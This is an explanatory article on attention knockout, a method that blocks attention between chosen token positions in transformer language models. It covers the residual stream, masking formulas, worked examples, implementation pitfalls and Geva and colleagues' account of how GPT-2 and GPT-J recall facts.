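# Attention knockout: blocking information flow between token positions in language models

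## How information moves between tokens in a transformer

Attention knockout is a method for finding which parts of a text a language model uses to make a prediction, and at what stage of the computation it uses them. It applies to the transformer, the neural-network design behind nearly all current language models. A transformer processes a text as a sequence of positions, one for each word or piece of a word, and an operation called attention passes information between them. Researchers block attention between chosen positions in chosen layers of the network and measure how the output changes. If the prediction gets much worse, that is evidence that the model needed the blocked connection.

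Geva, Bastings and colleagues introduced the method under the name "attention knockout" in *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models* (2023). They took the idea from genetics, where biologists disable a gene to learn what it does. They worked with the 48-layer, 1.5-billion-parameter version of GPT-2 and with GPT-J, which has 28 layers and 6 billion parameters. Both models are small and old by the standards of 2026, but the basic layout of transformers has changed little since. One of their example prompts, "Beats Music is owned by", which the models complete with "Apple", is enough to explain that layout.

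### The prompt and its parts

A factual prompt of this kind has a *subject*, the thing it is about (Beats Music), and a *relation*, the kind of fact requested (ownership). The answer, Apple, is the *attribute*. Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) call the attribute the "object" in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, but the triple is the same. Geva and colleagues count every token outside the subject as part of the relation, including both "is" and "owned".

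A tokenizer first cuts the text into tokens from a fixed vocabulary, which has about 50,000 entries in GPT-2 and GPT-J. It often splits names into several tokens, so "Pietro Mennea" becomes "Piet", "ro", "Men", "nea". It can also split the attribute, in which case the model's next token is only the beginning of the attribute, such as "Wash" for "Washington". For simplicity, we treat each word of the prompt as one token, so "Beats", "Music", "is", "owned" and "by" occupy positions 1 to 5. The model has to produce "Apple" from position 5, the *last position*.

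### The residual stream

The model first looks up a vector for each token in an embedding table. Call it $x_i^0$ for position $i$. In GPT-2 this starting vector also encodes where in the text the token stands. The vectors then go through the layers one after another, and each layer adds two updates to the vector at each position:

$$x_i^{\ell} = x_i^{\ell-1} + a_i^{\ell} + m_i^{\ell}$$

Here $a_i^{\ell}$ comes from the attention sublayer of layer $\ell$ and $m_i^{\ell}$ from its MLP sublayer (a multilayer perceptron, or feed-forward network). The formula leaves out normalization, which rescales each vector without mixing positions.

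The running sum $x_i$ is the *residual stream* at position $i$. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, describe it as a communication channel that does no processing of its own and that every layer reads from and adds to. What a layer writes stays there for all later layers unless some component removes it. Meng and colleagues draw the computation as a grid, with a row for each token and a column for each layer. An MLP works within a single row, while attention connects the rows.

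After the last layer, the model multiplies the final vector at position 5 by an unembedding matrix to get a score, or logit, for every token in the vocabulary. A softmax turns the logits into probabilities, and "Apple" gets the highest one if the model answers correctly. The other four positions also produce predictions, but for words already in the prompt, so the answer depends only on the final vector at position 5. That vector started as the embedding of "by", so any information the model uses about Beats Music and ownership must have reached position 5 by the end of the last layer.

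### What an attention head computes

Each attention sublayer contains several *heads*, which run in parallel and add their results together. A head multiplies the vector at each position by three learned matrices, $W_Q$, $W_K$ and $W_V$, to produce a query $q_i$, a key $k_i$ and a value $v_i$ for that position. The queries and keys determine which positions the head reads from, and the values contain the information it reads.

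For every pair of positions the head computes a score, the dot product of one position's query with the other's key:

$$s_{ij} = \frac{q_i \cdot k_j}{\sqrt{d_h}} + M_{ij}$$

The division by the square root of $d_h$, the length of the query and key vectors, keeps the scores from growing with the size of the head. The second term is the *causal mask*. It equals zero when $j \le i$ and minus infinity when $j > i$, that is, when position $j$ comes later in the text than position $i$. The head then turns each row of scores into weights with a softmax:

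$$A_{ij} = \frac{e^{s_{ij}}}{\sum_{m} e^{s_{im}}}$$

Since $e^{-\infty}$ is zero, later positions get no weight at all. The design goes back to Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues (2017), in *Attention Is All You Need*, who put the mask inside the softmax to stop information from flowing backwards from words the model has yet to predict. In matrix form, with the queries, keys and values of all positions stacked as rows, the head computes

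$$\text{softmax}\left(\frac{QK^{\top}}{\sqrt{d_h}} + M\right) V \, W_O$$

where $W_O$ is a further learned matrix that maps the result back to the width of the residual stream.

Because of the mask, position 1 ("Beats") can read only from itself. Position 2 ("Music") can also read from position 1, so it is the only subject position with access to the whole name. Position 5 can read from every position.

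The softmax runs over each row separately, so each row of weights sums to one. Suppose that in some head the five scores in the row for "by" are 0, 2, 0, 1 and 0 (invented numbers). The weights are then about 0.56 for "Music", 0.21 for "owned" and 0.08 for each of the other three. If the score of "owned" rises from 1 to 2, the weight on "Music" drops to 0.42, even though its score is still 2. Changing one score therefore changes every weight in the row, which matters when attention knockout removes positions from it.

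Some recent models relax this rule. According to the survey *Attention Sink in Transformers* (2026), MiMo-V2-Flash and OpenAI's gpt-oss add a learned number for each head to the denominator of the softmax. This extra term absorbs part of the total. *Heads of Security* (2026) explains that gpt-oss discards the absorbed share and does not scale the remaining weights back up. With an extra logit of 2 in the first version of the example, "Music" would get 0.36 and the five real tokens together would get only 0.64.

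Geva and colleagues treat each entry $A_{ij}$ as a weighted edge between two positions. An *attention edge* is the connection through which one position receives information from another in one head of one layer. The *source position* supplies the key and value, and the *target position* supplies the query and receives the information. When information moves from "Music" to "by", "Music" is the source and "by" is the target. Usage varies in the literature, and Geva and colleagues use the two words the other way round.

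### Why only attention crosses between positions

The MLP sublayer looks like this in GPT-2:

$$m_i^{\ell} = W_F \, \sigma\left(W_I \, (a_i^{\ell} + x_i^{\ell-1})\right)$$

$W_I$ and $W_F$ are learned matrices, and $\sigma$ is a nonlinear function applied to each number in turn. (GPT-J runs the two sublayers in parallel, so its MLP does not receive $a_i^{\ell}$ from the same layer.) The only position index in the formula is $i$, so the MLP at position 5, for example, takes only the vector at position 5 as input. The MLP uses the same matrices at every position. Vaswani and colleagues defined it this way in 2017, and *Attention mechanisms in neural networks* (2026) gives the same definition. The embedding, normalization and unembedding also treat each position separately.

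Attention sublayers are the only modules in a transformer that communicate between positions, so any critical information that moves from one position to another must pass through them. Geva and colleagues base their method on this fact. Without attention, the vector at position 5 in "Beats Music is owned by" would depend only on the token "by" and its position. The model would make the same prediction after any other five-token prompt ending in "by". Elhage and colleagues make the same observation about a model with no layers, which can only use the current token to predict the next one.

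The transfer can take more than one step. A head reads vectors that earlier layers have changed, so information from "Music" may move to "owned" in one layer and then from "owned" to "by" in a later one.

Geva and colleagues used gradients to estimate how much each position matters at each layer for this prompt. The gradients measure how strongly the score of "Apple" responds to small changes in each vector. In both models, the subject positions stay relevant until deep into the network. The word "owned" matters in the first few layers and then fades, apparently because the last position has already absorbed its information. By the final layer, nearly all the relevance is necessarily at position 5. The estimate fits the account above, but because it scores positions rather than edges, it doesn't show which reads brought the information to position 5 or whether the model could have done without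 them.

### Why a large attention weight is not enough

Attention weights are easy to extract and plot, but they don't fully show where a head's information comes from. What the head passes on depends on both the weights and the value vectors they multiply. A head at position 5 that puts 0.56 of its weight on "Music" may therefore not get most of its information from that token.

Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2020), in *Attention is Not Only a Weight*, rewrote the head's output as a sum of terms $A_{ij} f(x_j)$, where $f(x_j)$ is the source vector after the value and output matrices have acted on it. A long vector with a small weight can contribute more than a short vector with a large one. If $f$ has length 0.1 for "Music" and 2 for "owned", their contributions to the example head have lengths 0.06 and 0.41, so "owned" contributes more despite its smaller weight. Kobayashi and colleagues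 found this pattern in BERT, a 2018 model that reads text in both directions. Its heads put very large weights on separator tokens and punctuation, but the vectors at those tokens were so short that they contributed little information. For the separator token, the rank correlation between weight and vector length was −0.69. Elhage and colleagues saw something similar in small language models, where heads attend to certain tokens by default when nothing in the text matches (later work calls these tokens attention sinks).

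Removing a head's contribution to the residual stream may not change the model's output, even if the contribution is large. Later layers may not use it, or another head may have already supplied the same information. Elhage and colleagues also report hints that some heads and neurons erase what earlier layers have written.

The weight also doesn't show what information the head read from the source. By the middle layers, the vector at "Music" no longer represents only that word, because earlier heads and MLPs have added to it. Elhage and colleagues give an example of how misleading attention weights can be. *Induction heads* continue repeated sequences by attending to the token that followed an earlier occurrence of the current token. They can do this only because a head in an earlier layer has copied information about each token one position forward. The induction head's attention pattern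 is quite informative by itself, but the earlier head's pattern shows only that it attends to the previous token. It doesn't show that the induction head's attention depends on the copied information.

The dispute over whether attention weights explain a model's output is older than most of this work. Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, showed that very different attention weights can yield equivalent predictions, and concluded that standard attention modules do not explain the output. Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, replied that this depends on how one defines explanation, and that the alternative weights performed poorly on a simple diagnostic. Their tests used recurrent networks, an older design. *Attention Degradation, Function Token Anchoring, and the Limits of Attention-Based Intervention* (2026) says the question is still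 contested and notes that the early studies mostly examined text classifiers rather than models that generate text. Evidence from transformers has not made the weights look more trustworthy, however. For example, in the small number-theory model of *Transformers Learn the Mestre-Nagao Heuristic* (2026), the most influential input position receives almost no attention.

However that dispute is settled, an attention weight describes only what a head did in one run, not whether the model needed the connection. The direct way to find out is to run the model again with the connection removed. *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* (2026) traces the field's turn towards interventions to this reasoning. *Thought Anchors* (2025) uses the same reasoning in experiments that suppress all attention to a chosen sentence in a model's written reasoning, on the ground that attention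 weights "do not measure causality".

### Ablation and activation patching

Two families of intervention were in use before attention knockout, and most of the literature describes the method by comparison with them.

*Ablation* means removing the contribution of part of the model during a run and measuring how much worse the output gets. The simplest form replaces an internal vector with zeros, and a milder form replaces it with its average over many texts. Either can put the network into a state it never reaches in normal use. In *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024) associate this risk with zeroing in particular.

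*Activation patching* replaces one of a model's internal vectors with the corresponding vector from a run on a different text. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) gives an example in which the researcher saves vectors from a run on "The Louvre is in", inserts them one at a time into a run on "The Colosseum is in", and checks whether the output shifts from "Rome" towards "Paris". Because the prompts differ only in the landmark, a shift points to places where the model handles the landmark, rather than ones that only register an English sentence about a location.

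Papers differ in how they use the terms "patching" and "ablation". *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024) counts patching as a type of ablation, and Heimersheim and Nanda warn that "source" in patching means the run that supplies the vectors, not the source position in attention. Attention knockout is closer to ablation because it copies nothing from a second text. It removes a connection between two positions by setting extra entries in the attention mask to minus infinity, but leaves the vectors at both positions in place.

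## How to block an attention edge

Attention knockout extends the causal mask. It adds minus infinity to a few more scores, so that a chosen position can't read from certain earlier positions either. The full experiment has five steps:

1. Take a prompt that the model completes correctly, run the model normally and record the probability of its answer.
2. Choose the source positions, the target positions, the heads and a window of consecutive layers.
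3. In those heads and layers, add minus infinity to the score of every chosen source in the row of every chosen target, before the softmax.
4. Run the model on the same prompt with these changes and compare the output with the recorded one.
5. Move the window up by one layer and repeat steps 3 and 4 until it reaches the top of the network.

The resulting curve shows, for each depth, how much worse the answer gets when the targets can't read from the sources there. Geva and colleagues averaged such curves over about 1,200 prompts per model. They tested three sets of sources: the subject, the rest of the prompt and the last position itself. Their GPT-2 experiment therefore needs 3 × 48 blocked runs and one normal run for each prompt, or about 175,000 runs.

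### The formula and its vocabulary

Geva and colleagues write the intervention as a change to the mask $M$:

$$M_{rc}^{\ell+1,\,j} = -\infty \quad \text{for all } j \in [1, H]$$

The row $r$ is the position that attends, the column $c$ is the position it attends to, and $j$ runs over the $H$ heads of the layer. The superscript is $\ell+1$ because the output of layer $\ell$ is the input to the next layer's attention.

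Geva and colleagues swap the two terms, calling $r$ the "source position" and $c$ the "target position". Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Instruction Anchor*, apply the same kind of mask but call the tokens that supply information the source and the tokens that receive it the destination. Rows and columns are a more reliable guide than these names. The softmax runs along a row, so the row always belongs to the position that receives information. The 2023 paper also introduces the formula with the wrong condition, $r \le c$. The causal mask already blocks every edge from $r$ to a later $c$, so the condition has to be $c \le r$.

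### A worked example

One of Geva and colleagues' prompts asks for the field in which the economist Ludwig von Mises worked. Shorten it to "Ludwig von Mises worked in", and treat each word as one token. To stop the last position from reading the subject directly, the mask has to look like this, with readers in the rows and the three added entries in bold:

| | Ludwig | von | Mises | worked | in |
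|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Ludwig** | 0 | −∞ | −∞ | −∞ | −∞ |
| **von** | 0 | 0 | −∞ | −∞ | −∞ |
| **Mises** | 0 | 0 | 0 | −∞ | −∞ |
| **worked** | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | −∞ |
| **in** | **−∞** | **−∞** | **−∞** | 0 | 0 |

Only the bottom row differs from the ordinary causal mask. The token "worked" can still attend to the whole name, and "Mises" can still attend to "Ludwig" and "von".

GPT-2 XL has 48 layers with 25 heads each, and Geva and colleagues used windows of nine layers for it. Blocking attention from one target position to three source positions therefore removes 3 × 1 × 25 × 9 = 675 weights. In a five-token prompt, the causal mask leaves 15 weights open per head, so the knockout removes a fifth of the open weights inside the window and just under 4% of those in the whole network. A window centred near the bottom or top of the network is cut short and covers fewer layers, so the knockout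 blocks fewer weights there.

### Choosing sources and targets

Each pair of a source set and a target set tests a different hypothesis about where information travels. Khan, P and Shaik (2026), in *Deneb-Vritra*, worked through a long list of such pairs. They studied Laya, a model with 421 million parameters that picks one of several options for a text. Each option has a name and a description, and the model computes its score at a marker token in front of it. Khan and colleagues moved the names onto the wrong descriptions and counted how often their fine-tuned version of the model followed the name. It did so on 67% of 320 questions. They then blocked one kind of edge at a time in layers 14 to 17 of 28:

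| Target (reads) | Source (supplies) | Question | Name followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| marker | its option's name | Does the marker read the name? | 16% |
| marker | its option's description | Does it read the description? | 86% |
| marker | the text to be judged | Does it read the text? | 68% |
| marker | the question | Does it read the instruction? | 67% |
| marker | other options | Do markers compare options directly? | 67% |
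| name | its description | Do names take in their descriptions? | 72% |

The first two rows show that the name and the description compete. Without the name, the model mostly follows the description, and without the description it follows the name even more often. The rows with almost no change make it unlikely that just any block of this size in these layers would have had the same effect.

The choice of targets also decides how much of the source's influence the experiment can detect. Blocking one target tests whether that position reads the source directly, while blocking every later position tests whether the model needs any of them to read it. Abhinandan, Galeotti and colleagues (2026), in *Ask Twice, Look Twice*, tried both on Qwen3-VL-8B, a model that answers questions about images. With the question placed before the image, accuracy fell by 0.096 when they stopped only the last position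 from reading the image, and by 0.204 when they extended the block to the whole span after the question. They treat the wider block only as supporting evidence because its results were less clean.

*How VLMs Plan What's Next* (2026) divides the blocked edges more finely. It tests the connection between a "shape" token in a vision-language model's prompt and a later colon token. The model kept its answer in 99.7% of cases when only the colon token was blocked from attending to the shape token, and in 90.6% when only the tokens between the two were blocked from attending to it. Someone who ran only the first test might conclude that the shape token didn't matter much. The tokens in between are relay tokens, which pass information along, and they are a major difficulty in interpreting any knockout with a single target.

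### All heads or a few

Geva and colleagues block an edge in all heads of a layer at once. This tests whether information passes between the two positions in that layer, without the researcher having to know which heads carry it. Blocking the edge in only a few heads tests whether those heads matter.

Floro and Benedetto (2026), in *Cultural Binding Heads in Language Models*, did the second kind of experiment. They asked models questions such as which of two equally experienced presenters a festival should choose to speak on Feng Shui: a Chinese person, a Caucasian American, or either. They measured how much including a culturally related identity pushed the model towards naming a person instead of answering "either". They used attention patterns to pick two or three candidate heads in each of eight models, and in those heads blocked only the attention edges from the related identity to the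 cultural item. This reduced the effect by 9 to 23%. For comparison, they blocked the same edges in equal numbers of random heads from the same layers, with 100 draws for each of four models. None of the 400 draws changed the effect as much as the chosen heads did, and the average change was close to zero.

This effect is partial, so most of the association must survive the loss of these edges. In other cases, blocking a small group of heads has a larger effect. In *Where Verdicts Form and Hazards Get Lost* (2026), a study of safety judgments in vision-language models, blocking 20 selected heads removed 33 to 59% of the measured gap, compared with 2 to 9% for 20 random heads. The researchers chose the heads on one half of their text pairs and tested them on the other half, to guard against picking heads that fit the first half only by chance.

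Floro and Benedetto also made the block adjustable. They computed each chosen head's output twice, once normally and once with the edges blocked, and mixed the two:

$$o_{\text{scaled}} = o_{\text{blocked}} + \alpha\,(o_{\text{normal}} - o_{\text{blocked}})$$

Setting $\alpha = 0$ gives a full knockout, $\alpha = 1$ leaves the head unchanged, and larger values amplify the edges' contribution. In four of the eight models, the association grew steadily with $\alpha$. In both versions of Llama-3.1-8B, it dropped substantially at $\alpha = 3$, so amplifying an edge does not reliably have the opposite effect of blocking it.

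### One layer, a window or all layers

Blocking the edge in a single layer tests whether the transfer depends on that layer. Blocking it in all layers tests whether the direct connection matters at any depth, but doesn't show where. Blocking it in a sliding window of layers is a compromise that also makes it harder for information to get past the block through neighbouring layers.

The three versions can give quite different results for the same edges. In the Laya experiment, the model followed the name on 67% of questions without blocking. Blocking the markers from reading their names in layer 16 alone reduced this to about 26%, blocking layers 16 to 19 reduced it to 15%, and blocking all 28 layers reduced it to about 4%. Most of the effect comes from layer 16, but the layers around it duplicate part of what it does.

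Shi, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *VLA-Trace*, use the comparison as a diagnostic for models that control robots. They block attention in single layers, in windows of three, five and seven layers, and across all layers. If the all-layer block ruins performance but every window has only a mild effect, they conclude that the transfer is spread over many layers. If a narrow window alone ruins performance, they treat those layers as a candidate bottleneck. All-layer results alone can't distinguish the two cases.

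### During the prompt or during the answer

A language model first processes the whole prompt in one pass, called *prefill*, and stores the keys and values of every position in a cache. It then generates the answer token by token, and each new token reads from the cache. Geva and colleagues needed only prefill because they looked at a single predicted token.

When an answer is longer than one token, the code has to apply the block to the new row of attention scores that each generated token adds. Suppose the answer to the von Mises prompt takes two tokens. The model predicts the second from the position of the first, which has its own row. A block on the row for "in" doesn't affect this new row, so the model can attend to the name again when it predicts the second token. *A Systematic Study of Small Language Models on Abstract Reasoning Tasks* (2026) includes models with a separate encoder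 for the prompt and a decoder for the answer. In these models, it blocks all decoder positions from attending to a region of the prompt, and measures the average log probability of the answer tokens while feeding the model the correct answer.

Blocking attention separately during prefill and generation can show when a model uses a piece of information. Shi and colleagues did this with π0.5, which controls a robot from camera images and a written instruction. On one set of simulated tasks, the model succeeded 96% of the time with no blocking and 96.5% of the time when the positions that produce the robot's actions could not attend to the instruction. Success fell to 11.5% when image and instruction tokens could not attend to each other during prefill. The model therefore needed the instruction on these tasks, apparently to shape how it represented the images before it began to act. Blocking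 attention only during generation would have suggested that the model does not use the instruction.

*Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026) intervenes on the cache itself, setting the stored keys and values of chosen tokens to zero. This is similar to a knockout, but a zeroed key gives a score of 0 instead of minus infinity, so the position still takes up some attention weight while contributing nothing. In the example head from earlier, with scores of 0, 2, 0, 1 and 0, zeroing the key for "Music" would leave it with a weight of 0.15 instead of zero.

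### Why not just delete the token?

Deleting the subject from the von Mises prompt would leave "worked in", a different and rather odd text for the model to complete. The word "in" would move from position 5 to position 2, and the name would be unavailable at every position in every layer. A knockout keeps the prompt intact. Abhinandan and colleagues stress this point because readers might expect a model that can't attend to the question to be unable to answer it. When they blocked the last position from attending to the question in all 36 layers, accuracy with the question after the image fell only from 0.588 to 0.532. Every other position could still attend to the question, and the last position could attend to those positions.

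Blocking attention to a token becomes more like deleting it as the block covers more heads, layers and later positions. If no later position can attend to the token in any head of any layer, its content can't affect the prediction. The only remaining difference is that blocking leaves a gap in the position numbering, which deletion would close.

Ablating a head removes everything it contributes, whereas a knockout removes only what it reads from the chosen positions. Khan and colleagues compared the two on question types that they had not used to select heads or layers. The model followed the name on 75% of these questions. Replacing the outputs of the 80 most influential heads with their averages reduced this to 29%, but it also reduced accuracy on questions with the original names from 90% to 42%. Blocking the edges from markers to names in layers 14 to 17 reduced the rate of following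 the name to 19% and left accuracy at 90%. The 80 heads evidently do other things besides reading names, and blocking the edges leaves those functions intact.

### Getting the code right

Most current software computes attention with a *fused kernel*, a single optimized operation on the graphics processor that never writes out the full table of scores. Many of these kernels don't accept a custom mask, and few allow a different mask for each head or return the attention weights. Researchers therefore often switch to a slower "eager" implementation, which computes the scores, the softmax and the weighted sum as separate steps. They attach *hooks*, small functions that change a value while the model runs.

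Replacing the attention code can itself change the output slightly, so the first test is to run the modified model with nothing blocked. Khan and colleagues did this on 48 questions. The scores differed from the original code's by at most 0.00006, and the chosen answer never changed. They also checked that every row of attention weights still summed to one.

A causal model allows a stricter test of the block. If the last position is the only target, no other position reads from it, so the vectors at all earlier positions should match the normal run in every layer. Any difference means the code has blocked the wrong row, probably because someone swapped the source and the target. The attention weights on the blocked edges should also be exactly zero in the chosen layers and unchanged in the layers before them.

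A few errors are easy to make:

- Blocking an entire row. If a position can't read from anything, including itself, the softmax has to divide zero by zero. Many programs use a large negative number in place of minus infinity, which avoids the crash but hides the mistake, because subtracting the same amount from every score leaves the softmax unchanged.
- Blocking the wrong layers. Khan and colleagues count layers from zero, while the formulas of Geva and colleagues count them from one.
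- Leaving a hook in place. The tutorial *How to transformer mechanistic interpretability in 50 lines* warns that hooks added in the software library it uses stay active until the user resets them. A forgotten hook would put a block into the supposedly normal run.
- Moving code between models without adjusting it. The published code of Geva and colleagues finds the parts of the network by name, and the names differ between models. The first MLP matrix, for instance, is "c_fc" in GPT-2 and "fc_in" in GPT-J.

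### Where the method came from

Geva and colleagues credit the term "knockout" to both genetics and Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022). *Interpretability in the Wild*, the 2022 paper, had already used the term for removing parts of a language model. Wang and colleagues knocked out whole components of a small GPT-2 model by replacing their activations with an average over similar prompts, after finding that setting them to zero gave noisy results. Geva and colleagues' 2023 method blocks connections between token positions instead of whole components.

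A few months earlier, Deiseroth, Deb and colleagues (2023) had manipulated attention scores in *ATMAN* for a different purpose, to show users which parts of an input had led to a model's output while using few computing resources. Their method, AtMan, takes one input token at a time and multiplies its scores by $1 - f$ in all heads and layers. They set $f$ to 0.9, so a score of 2 becomes 0.2, and in the example head the weight on "Music" would drop from 0.56 to 0.18. The method then measures how much less likely the original completion becomes. Suppressing "burgers" in the prompt "Ben likes to eat burgers and" raised the loss on the completion "fries" from 1.72 to 14.2, more than suppressing any other word did.

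AtMan weakens a token at every layer, for every position that attends to it, so it ranks the parts of the input but doesn't trace how information moves through the network. Deiseroth and colleagues chose mild suppression deliberately, and report that masking tokens completely did not give satisfying explanations. However, AtMan's multiplication moves a score towards zero, which raises a negative score and makes the head attend to the token more. Adding minus infinity blocks the edge whatever its score was.

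Mohebbi, Zuidema and colleagues (2023) proposed a third approach, value zeroing, in *Quantifying Context Mixing in Transformers*, at about the same time as attention knockout appeared. Value zeroing sets a token's value vector to zero and measures how much the representations of other tokens change. They tested it on encoder models, which read text in both directions. Geva and colleagues say it has the same blocking effect as their own attention knockout, although value zeroing leaves the attention weights unchanged and a knockout redistributes them.

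## The route from subject to answer in factual recall

Geva and colleagues developed the method to find out how a model completes "Beats Music is owned by" with "Apple". The model has to combine information about the company with information about ownership. It could do this at the token "owned" and pass the resulting answer to "by", or it could move the two kinds of information to "by" separately and combine them there.

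Their experiments support the view that the model collects subject and relation information separately, in three steps. First, early layers add facts about the subject to its last token ("Music"). Next, information about the relation reaches the last position. Finally, the last position uses that information to extract the right attribute from the subject. Attention knockout supports only part of this account, and the evidence for the rest comes from other methods.

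### When information reaches the last position

The prompts came from CounterFact, a dataset of factual statements that Meng and colleagues published in 2022. For each model, Geva and colleagues randomly sampled prompts that it completed correctly, 1,209 for GPT-2 and 1,199 for GPT-J. They used windows of nine layers in GPT-2 and five in GPT-J, a little under a fifth of each model's layers.

Each drop is the relative change in the probability of the original answer, so a fall from 0.5 to 0.2 counts as a 60% drop. Blocking the last position from attending to the subject tokens reduced the probability by up to 60%, with the largest drops in the middle and upper layers. Blocking it from attending to the non-subject tokens reduced the probability by 35 to 45%, and this drop occurred in earlier layers. In both models, the last position seems to receive information about the relation before information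 about the subject.

This order might reflect word order, since many prompts start with the subject. Geva and colleagues therefore split the prompts into those that start with the subject and those, like "The headquarter of WWE is in", where other words come before it. Subject information reached the last position in the same layers in both groups. The results for non-subject tokens were less consistent. Blocking them did more damage, spread over all the layers, when some of them came before the subject. Geva and colleagues attribute this to the first token of the prompt, which GPT-style models depend on regardless of what it is. The late arrival of subject information is therefore the more robust part of the result. The overall pattern also held for windows of 1 to 21 layers, except that single-layer blocks on the relation had no clear effect in GPT-2.

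### Which subject token matters

Geva and colleagues expected the useful information to collect at the subject's last token, since it is the only subject token that can attend to the whole name. They tested this in GPT-2 by blocking attention from the last position of the prompt to every subject token except one. The prediction usually stayed intact when the exception was the subject's last token, but its probability typically fell by 50 to 100% when the exception was the first or second-to-last token.

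### What the subject's last token contains

The knockout shows that "by" depends on information from "Music", but not what that information is. To find out, Geva and colleagues used *vocabulary projection*, also known as the logit lens. They multiplied an intermediate vector by the unembedding matrix, as if it were the final vector, and checked which tokens scored highest. At layer 40 of GPT-2, the top tokens for "Iron Man" include "Marvel", "Avenger", "armor" and "Stark". At layer 22 of GPT-J, those for the American football player Joe Montana include "NFL", "quarterback" and "retired".

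To measure this over the whole dataset, they retrieved Wikipedia paragraphs about each subject and removed common words and fragments. This left about 1,150 candidate tokens per subject for GPT-2. The *attributes rate* is the share of a vector's top 50 tokens that appear among these candidates. At the subject's last token, the rate rose through the layers to nearly 50%, and in the middle and upper layers it was much higher than at the subject's first token, the token after the subject or the last position of the prompt.

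The associations were mostly absent from the embedding table. The average of the subject's token embeddings had an attributes rate of 4.1% in GPT-2 and 11.5% in GPT-J, and even the highest-scoring token in each subject averaged 19.3% and 28.6%. To find out which part of the network added the associations, Geva and colleagues ablated sublayers by zeroing their outputs at the subject's last token for ten consecutive layers. Removing early MLPs lowered the attributes rate at layer 40 of GPT-2 by about 88%, while removing attention sublayers lowered it by less than 30%. For "Beats Music", one of the most active components of the MLP in layer 20 promotes "Apple", "iPod" and "iOS", along with words such as "software" and "cloud".

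The attributes rate is a rough measure. It counts any uncommon word that appears in text about the subject, whether or not the word states a fact about it. Geva and colleagues acknowledge that vocabulary projection is also an approximation and works worst in early layers. They argue that this can't explain the whole increase in the attributes rate, because the rate was still rising in the last few layers, where the projection is more accurate.

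### How the last position gets the answer

Even if the vector at "Music" holds dozens of associations, the model still has to select "Apple". Geva and colleagues suspected that attention makes this selection, so they projected the output of each attention sublayer at the last position onto the vocabulary. They counted an *extraction event* whenever the top token matched the model's final prediction. The *extraction rate* is the share of prompts with an extraction event in at least one layer.

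In GPT-2 the extraction rate was 68.2% for attention and 31.3% for the MLPs. In GPT-J it was 76.7% and 41%. The attention events clustered in the upper layers, where blocking the subject had also done the most damage. Geva and colleagues then measured the attention rate again while blocking the last position from reading various tokens:

| Tokens that the last position can't read | GPT-2 | GPT-J |
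|---|---|---|
| none | 68.2% | 76.7% |
| the whole subject | 30.2% | 27.8% |
| only the subject's last token | 37.7% | 41.1% |
| all non-subject tokens, including itself | 31.5% | 45.6% |
| only itself | 39.4% | 46.7% |
| all except the subject's last token and itself | 44.4% | 34.8% |

Blocking attention to the subject more than halves the extraction rate in both models, which ties extraction to the subject. In the final row, the last position can attend only to itself and the subject's last token. GPT-2's rate is higher in this setting than when either of those two positions is blocked and everything else is kept. This supports the idea that the last position combines what it already holds with what it reads from the subject's last token. GPT-J doesn't show the same concentration, since keeping only those two positions lowers its rate more than blocking either one.

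The table also shows that extraction doesn't depend on the subject alone. Nearly a third of GPT-2 prompts still had an extraction event when the whole subject was blocked. Some of that information may have reached the last position through relay tokens. In other cases the relation may have been enough to suggest a common answer.

Attention, or the last position's query, selects one of the many associations at the subject rather than just copying the strongest. Geva and colleagues looked up the attribute's rank in the projection of the subject vector at each extraction event. Its average rank was about 1,000 out of some 50,000 tokens, while in the attention output it ranked first by definition.

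They also tested whether extraction needs the enriched version of the subject. They copied the subject's vectors from an early layer and fed them to the attention sublayers of later layers, bypassing the processing in between. This reduced the extraction rate in GPT-2 by up to 50%. Doing the same to the non-subject tokens had a weaker effect, which suggests that their vectors are ready for use in very early layers.

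Finally, they looked for facts in the weights of the attention heads. They converted the combined effect of each head's value and output matrices into a table from input tokens to output tokens. One head in layer 37 of GPT-2, for example, maps "iPod" to "Apple". For 30.2% of the extraction events in GPT-2 and 39.3% in GPT-J, they found a head that mapped one of the subject's tokens to the attribute. Some factual knowledge may therefore be stored in attention weights, although most earlier work had looked for it in MLPs. The method is approximate because it uses raw token embeddings instead of the processed vectors that heads receive.

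### How well the evidence supports each step

| Step | Evidence from attention knockout | Evidence from other methods |
|---|---|---|
| Subject enrichment | The last position mainly needs the subject's last token | Vocabulary projection finds many associations there; MLP ablation removes most of them |
| Relation transfer | The last position needs the non-subject tokens in earlier layers | Early vectors at these positions work almost as well as later ones |
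| Attribute extraction | The last position needs the subject in middle and upper layers, and blocking it halves the extraction rate | Vocabulary projection finds the attribute in attention outputs |

The claim that the relation is transferred to the last position has the least direct support. The knockout shows that some information from the non-subject tokens matters early on, but blocking all of these tokens removes information about grammar and topic as well as the relation. Geva and colleagues infer from the timing and the extraction experiments that the last position then uses the relation as a query.

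The account also covers only prompts that the models answered correctly, and in GPT-2 about a third of those had no attention extraction event. The same route can carry wrong answers. *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (2025) measured how much the subject contributes to the last position through attention in LLaMA-3-8B, without blocking any attention. In the middle layers, the contributions were large for correct answers and for false answers based on associations with the subject, but smaller for false answers unconnected to the subject. A strong flow from the subject therefore shows that the model is drawing on its associations with the subject, which may be false.

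Even so, the account became standard. *Tracing Relational Knowledge Recall in Large Language Models* (2026) calls a version of it the "canonical picture". *Mamba Knockout for Unraveling Factual Information Flow* (2025) reports the late drop from blocking the subject even in Mamba, which has no ordinary attention.

### Subject enrichment in newer models

Choe, Cho and colleagues (2025), in *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?*, tested the enrichment step on 17 models from the GPT, LLaMA, Qwen and DeepSeek families. They zeroed the outputs of attention or MLP sublayers at the subject's last token, five layers at a time, and counted how many of the model's top 50 tokens were related to the subject, accepting close synonyms. They call this a knockout, but it removes whole sublayer outputs rather than single attention edges.

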